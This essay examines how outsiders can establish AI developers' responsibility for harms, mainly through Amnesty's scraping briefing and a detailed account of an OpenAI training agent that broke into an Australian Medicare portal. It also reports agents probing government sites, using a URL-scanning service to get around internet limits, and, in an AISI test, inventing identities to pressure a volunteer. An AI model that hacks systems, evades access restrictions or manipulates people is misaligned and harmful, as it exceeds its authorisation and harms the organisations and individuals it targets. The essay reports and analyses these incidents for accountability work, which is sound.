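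To show that software contributed to a strike such as the one at Minab, an investigator would need the record of the target's nomination, the date of the underlying database entry, the system's version and output, and the time the approving officer spent on it. None of this is necessary to hold the United States responsible, because its forces fired the missile. The records help establish whether suppliers are responsible and whether individual officers are guilty, and they help prevent a repetition. An organisation can therefore call a strike unlawful without knowing whether AI was involved, but it should not write that a developer contributed if its only evidence is that the army had a contract for the developer's model.

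A developer in this position is at least directly linked to the harm if its product played a part in it, and under the Guiding Principles it should use its influence. Anthropic's experience shows how difficult this can be when the customer is an army. Its contract limited mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and when the company refused to change these terms, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, according to Amnesty International. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, and the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A California court had found a parallel designation unconstitutional. The contract's limits would not have covered a mistaken recommendation that an officer approved, even if the army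 had kept to both.

### Violations by design

Amnesty's *Unlawful by design*, published on 28 May 2026, argues that developers violate rights when they build their systems, before anyone uses them. Assigning responsibility this way does not require tracing an incident back through a chain of companies. Amnesty assessed products including ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Midjourney and DeepSeek against human rights standards, using academic studies, press reports, other organisations' research and the companies' own documents. It did not interview affected people or run its own tests.

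Amnesty's central argument is that most large commercial models are incompatible with the right to privacy because they could not exist without mass web scraping, the automated copying of material from websites. Personal information remains protected after someone posts it publicly, and any interference with privacy must have a clear legal basis and a legitimate aim, and must be necessary and proportionate. Amnesty holds that mass, indiscriminate collection without people's knowledge or consent can never be proportionate, a position it developed for facial recognition. It therefore argues that states should prohibit these models.

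If this is right, assigning responsibility is simple. The developer caused or contributed to the violation by choosing what to collect, or by choosing to train on what others had collected. The later conduct of vendors, agencies and users does not change this.

There is strong evidence that developers scraped the web. Amnesty cites reports that up to 60% of the training data for systems like ChatGPT came from Common Crawl, a public archive that had covered at least 60 million web domains. OpenAI's 2020 paper shows that the web's share of GPT-3's training data was higher, because much of the remainder also came from web pages. In 2023, researchers got ChatGPT to reveal personal details from its training data by telling it to repeat the word "poem" forever. This test showed that the model had retained some personal data, which researchers could not have established from a privacy policy.

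There is less evidence about current models. Amnesty acknowledges that information on GPT-5's training data is unavailable and calls it "highly likely" that newer models build on similar collections. That inference is reasonable, but it provides little evidence of what companies now filter out.

Amnesty International wrote to ten companies, and five replied. Microsoft and Amazon mainly addressed the environmental effects of data centres. Intel described its human rights policies and said it might not control every use of its products. Meta said it lacked the time to answer each point and sent links to its reports. OpenAI said it excluded sources that gather large amounts of personal data and trained its models to refuse requests for private information. Amnesty answered that it had not verified these claims and that they did not directly affect its findings.

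Training a model to refuse requests does not affect data the company has already collected, so Amnesty can fairly set that measure aside. Excluding sources is more relevant because the briefing defines unlawful scraping as bulk collection "without protection against non-consensual collection of personal data", and OpenAI was claiming to have some protection. Amnesty needed to explain why that protection was inadequate. The accompanying press release, Amnesty International's *Enormous data pipelines powering major generative AI systems* (2026), omits the condition about protection, so under its definition any bulk collection of training data from the web would count as unlawful.

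Data protection regulators have not accepted such a broad rule. EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft from the board of EU data protection authorities, allows a private company to scrape personal data on the basis of a legitimate interest if the scraping is necessary for that interest and people's rights do not outweigh it. Its suggested safeguards include excluding websites that structurally contain certain types of data, which is similar to what OpenAI says it does. Britain's regulator, the ICO, takes a similar view in *The lawful basis for web scraping to train generative AI models*. It describes legitimate interests as realistically the only lawful basis available, but developers still have to pass a three-part test.

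Amnesty can reply that, under the Guiding Principles, companies should respect human rights even where national law requires less. This is a good answer to a company that relies on legal compliance alone. But the regulators' tests also cover necessity and people's rights, and the result can differ from case to case. Amnesty's comparison with facial recognition is not enough to rule out such differences, because a facial recognition database exists to identify the people in it, while a language model usually reveals personal details only as a by-product. The German ruling that Amnesty cites against OpenAI concerned copyright in song lyrics, not privacy.

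The briefing also reverses the burden of proof by stating that developers' scraping "should be considered unlawful" where they do not disclose where their data came from and have no process for excluding personal data. Legislators could sensibly adopt such a rule, since only the developer knows what it collected. But when the rule is used to reach a finding about a particular company, it treats missing evidence as proof. The briefing's wording also varies. Parts of it say the products "appear incompatible" with human rights law or "risk violating" privacy, while its summary calls them "fundamentally incompatible" and the press release calls them "unlawful by design".

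The approach works less well for harms that depend on how people use a system. Amnesty cites an Australian study in which OpenAI's image generator depicted about 70% of pharmacists as men, although 64% of Australian pharmacists are women. This shows that the product tended to produce biased images when the researchers tested it. To hold the developer responsible for discrimination against an actual pharmacist, an investigator would still need to find out who used the images, for what purpose, and with what effect.

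## Getting records that companies and governments hold

In June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government website with figures on public health spending, and read files not meant for the public. Services Australia, which runs the site, learned of it only because OpenAI sent an email almost three months later. The case is a good test of the fifth premise, that outsiders can get the records this work requires.

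### The Medicare statistics portal

The agent ran on an experimental internal model. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the breach happened during training and the model lacked the safeguards of its public products. This was therefore not strictly a harm caused by a deployed system. But the website was real, and an investigator looking into a public product would have the same trouble getting records.

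Most of what is known about the response comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to build a timeline. The agent, which had been asked to research medical spending, entered the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time. The prime minister gave the date as 18 June, which was still the date in California.

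OpenAI's security team had documented the event by 12 August. The team found it in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which began after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. On 10 September the team emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for reports of security flaws. Staff there saw the email the next afternoon, began checking it on Monday 14 September and confirmed the flaw the next day. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

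The agency had confirmed the flaw but still did not know what the agent had done with it. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, he said that no personal information was "believed to have been accessed" and that a forensic investigation was still determining which other systems were affected.

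OpenAI wrote in the email that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI's later public statement included credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Someone who had only the email could not have spotted the mistake.

OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the company said it had waited so that it could give the government a full account, and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Hashim (2026) points out in *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI's Australia incident* that on 16 September OpenAI published a reporting framework that "favors disclosure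 even when significance is uncertain" and disclosed several other incidents, but not this one. There can be a good reason not to disclose a flaw publicly until an agency has repaired it, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apparently didn't mention the breach when he met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September.

| Record | Who held it | What it could establish | What the public has |
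|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's activity log and its instructions | OpenAI | What the agent tried, read and wrote | OpenAI's description |
| Any server records from the portal | Services Australia | Which requests arrived and what the server sent back | Ministers' statements |
| Emails and texts about the response | OpenAI, agencies and ministers' offices | Who knew, and when | Almost 100 pages |
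| Findings of the government's rapid review | The prime minister's department | An official account of what went wrong | 18 recommendations |
| Old copies of the portal's code | The Internet Archive | Whether the site admitted visitors without a password | All of it |

The government released the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November and accepted them all, but did not release the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Under the recommendations, the government would consider mandatory, time-limited reporting of AI safety incidents, and officials would explore a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) reports that Albanese also promised a safety regulator and that the new rules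 will include independent checks of the most advanced models. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

### What outsiders found without OpenAI's logs

Outsiders established some facts on their own. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, examined archived copies of the portal's code and found that since an upgrade in March 2025 the site had directed visitors to a part that needed no login. He suggested that the agent may only have followed the site's directions. This was careful work with public evidence, but it described the site's setup rather than the agent's actions. OpenAI later stated that the model ran commands on the server and took credentials, which goes well beyond reading an open page, so the innocent explanation is probably incomplete at best. Martin noted that neither side had released the agent's logs.

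Transluce, a non-profit research lab, investigated the same events by searching the public records of a service that scans web addresses for security threats (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026, *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*). Agents had been using the service to get around limits on their internet access, and it had recorded their requests. The researchers found attempts to break into three providers of public data, including the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 20 and 21 June. They linked the attempts on the institute and one other provider to a group of agents that OpenAI had confirmed as its own. None of the attempts appeared to have succeeded, though the researchers could not rule out a success that left no public trace.

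A week later, the same lab stated its confidence in each attribution more explicitly. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, found more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site in a Portuguese web archive. More than 10,000 of them carried a tag beginning with "oai", and nearly all of those matched one question in a published test of web research. The tag could have been faked, but an impostor would have had little reason to look up school statistics that way. The researchers declined to attribute similar attempts against Canada's national archive to OpenAI with confidence. They also wrote that the purpose of some requests was unclear without the agents' reasoning. According to Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, the forensics company Asymmetric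 Security reported on 1 October that OpenAI's agents had accessed data from 55 websites, most of it public.

An NGO working alone could therefore have shown that agents very probably run by OpenAI were probing government websites in June, and that the Medicare portal allowed guest access. It could not have shown that an agent entered the portal, what it took, what it had been told to do, or when the company found out. Even the evidence available to the NGO existed only because the agents happened to pass through services that publish their records.

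The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, by contrast already had the transcripts when its own test agents misbehaved. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how its security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July 2026, during a test in which agents had to solve a security challenge. Staff stopped every run within about an hour. They then reviewed the transcripts of all 122 runs, with software and by hand, and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. In the worst case, an agent invented identities to pressure a volunteer into approving malicious code. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

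AISI had records of every run, so it could calculate how often the agents took these actions. Outsiders nearly always lack the total number of runs needed to do this. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). These rates apply only to AISI's set-up, which had open internet access and the developers' filters switched off. In some runs, the instructions also made the task look impossible by legitimate means when it was not. Even with complete transcripts, AISI could not be certain when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

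AISI was also investigating itself. Readers can check parts of its account against what the agents left in public view, and AISI says it intends to have METR, an independent research organisation, review the incident. But AISI controlled the transcripts, and that control would let an organisation understate its own mistakes if it wanted to.

### Seven ways to ask

Most outsiders have to obtain records from somebody who would prefer to keep them. The times in the table are rough.

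| Route | Who may use it | What it can yield | How long it takes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom of information | Anyone, in many countries | Official emails, contracts and assessments, sometimes code or data | About a month by law, often much longer | Exemptions; the law rarely covers companies |
| Personal data request | The person concerned, or someone she authorises | Her own data, scores and conversations | One month in the EU, or three for complex requests | Covers one person; the reply may be incomplete |
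| Procurement files | Anyone | The supplier, price and specification | Minutes if published | Redactions; systems built in-house leave no tender |
| EU Digital Services Act | Researchers whom a regulator approves | Internal data from the largest platforms and search engines | About four months for a decision, then delivery | Excludes most AI systems |
| Court disclosure | The parties to a lawsuit | Logs, internal emails, sworn testimony | Often years | Cost, sealed files, settlements |
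| Whistleblowers | Whoever the source trusts | Problems nobody outside knew to ask about | Unpredictable | Partial documents; danger to the source |
| Voluntary sharing | Whoever the holder chooses | Potentially everything | Days, or never | The holder selects what to share |

Freedom of information requests work best when a public body holds the technical files itself. Even then they are slow, as Lighthouse Reports found in Rotterdam and Sweden. When a company holds the files, a request tends to produce correspondence instead. DISR (2026), a release by Australia's industry department, includes an email from OpenAI headed "Confidential briefing" about its plan to open an Australian office, with names and whole blocks of text removed. The prime minister's department, PM&C, released officials' emails about a visit by senior OpenAI staff. These documents are useful for studying lobbying, but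 they contain nothing about how a system behaved.

The Medicare emails became public through parliament instead. An NGO has to persuade a senator to table a request in the Senate, but it may get an answer sooner than through an ordinary request.

People can request the personal data that a company holds on them and pool what they receive. Drivers for Uber and Ola did this in the Netherlands with the help of a campaign group, Worker Info Exchange. They sued in 2020 over incomplete replies, and in April 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam ordered the companies to disclose more about automated decisions, including some dismissals. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice strengthened the right to this information in a case about credit scoring. It held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure actually used on their data, and that a company claiming a trade secret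 must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the person's interest in access against the company's interest in secrecy. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies refuse requests that people "abuse" for purposes other than data protection, a description that could easily fit requests made to investigate a company.

Procurement files are a good place to start because an investigator can use them to identify other records. If a specification requires monthly accuracy reports, for example, someone should have them. The investigator can then request those reports by name, which is harder to refuse than a request for "all documents about the algorithm".

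Researchers have been able to apply for internal platform data under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act since 29 October 2025. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, and study systemic risks in the EU. A non-profit may qualify if research is central to its work, and a wider group can request data that is already public. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Researchers could apply for data to repeat Amnesty's TikTok study with real users' feeds. Article 40 does not cover a welfare agency's risk scores, and it covers a chatbot only if the Commission designates the service as a very large platform or search engine.

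Court disclosure gives the deepest access to records. In the copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and others, a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Lawyers and their experts can study them under a confidentiality order, but the public can't, and a settlement may end the case before anyone describes them in open court. An NGO that isn't a party can ask a judge to unseal a document, but only if it knows the document exists.

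Whistleblowers have produced some of the best evidence about technology companies, including Frances Haugen's documents on Facebook. A whistleblower copies what she can reach and thinks important, so an investigator should ask what the whistleblower could not see. Voluntary sharing has the opposite bias, because the company chooses what to release. According to Smalley and Greig, Anthropic revealed in July 2026 that its agents had compromised at least three organisations but did not name them. Hashim writes that Google discovered in July that its models had hacked other companies, but the company disclosed nothing until *The Wall Street Journal* reported it in September.

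### Reporting laws in the EU, California and New York

Legislators have begun to require companies to keep records of incidents and to report them, mostly to officials.

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules. They are strictest for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes software for deciding who gets public benefits. These systems must log events automatically, and the provider (the developer or vendor) and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. The provider must report a serious incident to a national regulator within 15 days of learning of it, or 10 days if someone may have died because of it. Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so wrongful discrimination can count even if nobody is physically hurt.

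The Act also gives public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, a right to documentation on high-risk systems where they need it for their work. If the documents aren't enough to tell whether the law was broken, these bodies can ask for a technical test of the system. NGOs have no such right. They can complain to one of these bodies, but it might decide not to use its powers.

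These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU agreed that year to postpone the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. So for more than three years, a welfare agency that buys a scoring program today may have no duty under the Act to log what the program does.

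If a deployer keeps logs for only six months, an investigator who needs nearly two years to get the files, as Lighthouse did in Rotterdam, could win access and find that the deployer had lawfully deleted every relevant entry. An early letter asking the deployer to preserve the logs could prevent this.

Separate rules cover the most powerful general-purpose models. Their developers have had to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. The logging rules may not cover a companion chatbot that encourages a teenager to hurt himself, because the Act does not normally treat chatbots as high-risk.

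California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report and otherwise follows California's law fairly closely.

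The California definition is narrow. It covers deaths and injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm from a catastrophic risk (one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage), and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes such a catastrophe materially more likely. The Medicare breach injured nobody and, on the published facts, probably did not qualify. A wrongly stopped benefit would not qualify either, and a suicide after conversations with a chatbot would not in most cases.

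The public will see little of what companies report. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. EU regulators must protect trade secrets and have no general duty to publish the reports they receive. The EU's AI Act sets up a public register in which government deployers must list their high-risk systems, so a benefit claimant could at least learn that a system exists. But entries for policing, migration and border control go in a non-public section, and those are the fields in which Amnesty most wants risk profiling banned.

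For an NGO, the main value of these laws may be indirect. A company that must file a report within 15 days has to create a dated document, which a court, a parliament or a whistleblower can later make public. If Australia had had such a rule, OpenAI's deadline would have passed in late August, two weeks before it sent its email.

### Lawsuits and closed accounts

Researchers who can't get records sometimes collect the evidence themselves, but companies' terms of service often forbid methods they need, such as automated collection or accounts under invented names. In the United States, breaking such terms is usually a matter of contract and not a crime. A federal judge took that view in 2020 in *Sandvig v. Barr*, a case brought by academics who wanted to test job sites for discrimination. A company can still sue researchers or close their accounts.

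X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in July 2023, after the group had collected posts to study hate speech on the platform. X claimed that it had lost tens of millions of dollars in advertising. In March 2024 a federal judge dismissed the case and concluded that X's real aim was to punish the group for its criticism. X appealed. Although the group won at first instance, it had to do months of legal work, and a smaller group might have dropped the research after the first legal letter.

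Companies can also obstruct researchers by closing their accounts, which costs less than suing them and doesn't require a judge's approval. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose volunteers had installed a browser extension to record the political advertisements they saw. Facebook cited a privacy settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, but an official at the agency said publicly that the settlement did not require this. The AI company Midjourney repeatedly banned Reid Southen, a film artist, while he was showing that its image generator could reproduce scenes from well-known films.

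Governments can add to the risk. In December 2025 the US State Department moved to exclude the Center's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, from the country, accusing him and four other Europeans of working to censor Americans. Ahmed was a lawful permanent resident, and a judge temporarily barred the authorities from detaining him.

Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour for AI research in 2024, and hundreds of researchers signed a letter in support. Companies would promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts for testing systems in good faith, provided the researchers protect users' privacy and report dangerous flaws before publishing them. An independent reviewer would settle disputes. Many software companies already offer security researchers similar protections.

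The proposal deals fairly well with malicious users who claim to be researchers, because protection depends on what people did rather than what they call themselves. Someone who sold a flaw instead of reporting it would lose protection. The proposal's weakness is that a company can withdraw a voluntary promise when the research becomes embarrassing. A statute would be firmer. Neither a voluntary promise nor a statute would bind a foreign ministry or give researchers any logs.

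### Privacy, security and trade secrets

Outsiders can sometimes get records about AI systems, usually because a public body holds them, a user donates them or a court orders their release. When a company has the only copy, outsiders mostly depend on the company's consent. Whether the law should change that depends on what the records contain.

Privacy is a strong reason to restrict access to users' conversations. The users in the 20 million ChatGPT conversations did not agree to let a newspaper's experts read them, and someone who describes her job, town and divorce can still be identified after her name is removed. But privacy is a weak reason to withhold the log of an agent that OpenAI was training with no user involved. OpenAI could remove any personal information or credentials the agent had picked up and release the rest.

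Security is a better argument for secrecy in the Medicare case, at least for a time, because a full log would have shown other people how to get in. But the portal was offline by 25 September, and the case for secrecy becomes much weaker once its operators have repaired the flaw and replaced the exposed credentials. The same flaw may exist elsewhere, which would justify removing technical details from the log but not the times, the instructions or the list of files.

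Companies often claim that records are trade secrets without explaining why. Publishing a model's weights or training methods could help a competitor, but it is hard to see what a competitor would gain from knowing when an agent entered a government website, or how often a scoring system was wrong about women. It would be sensible to extend the Court of Justice's rule on credit scores to these records, because it requires the company to show the alleged secret to someone who can judge the claim.

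Wider access therefore does not require publication. A law could require a company to give the complete record of a serious incident to an independent examiner, who would report publicly on whether the company's account matched it. NGOs could submit questions, and a second examiner could recheck disputed points, much as Citizen Lab rechecked Amnesty's phones. An examiner who had OpenAI's log in September would probably have caught the error about the credentials. NGOs would still rely on someone else's reading of evidence they could not see, so it would matter a great deal who appoints and pays the examiner.
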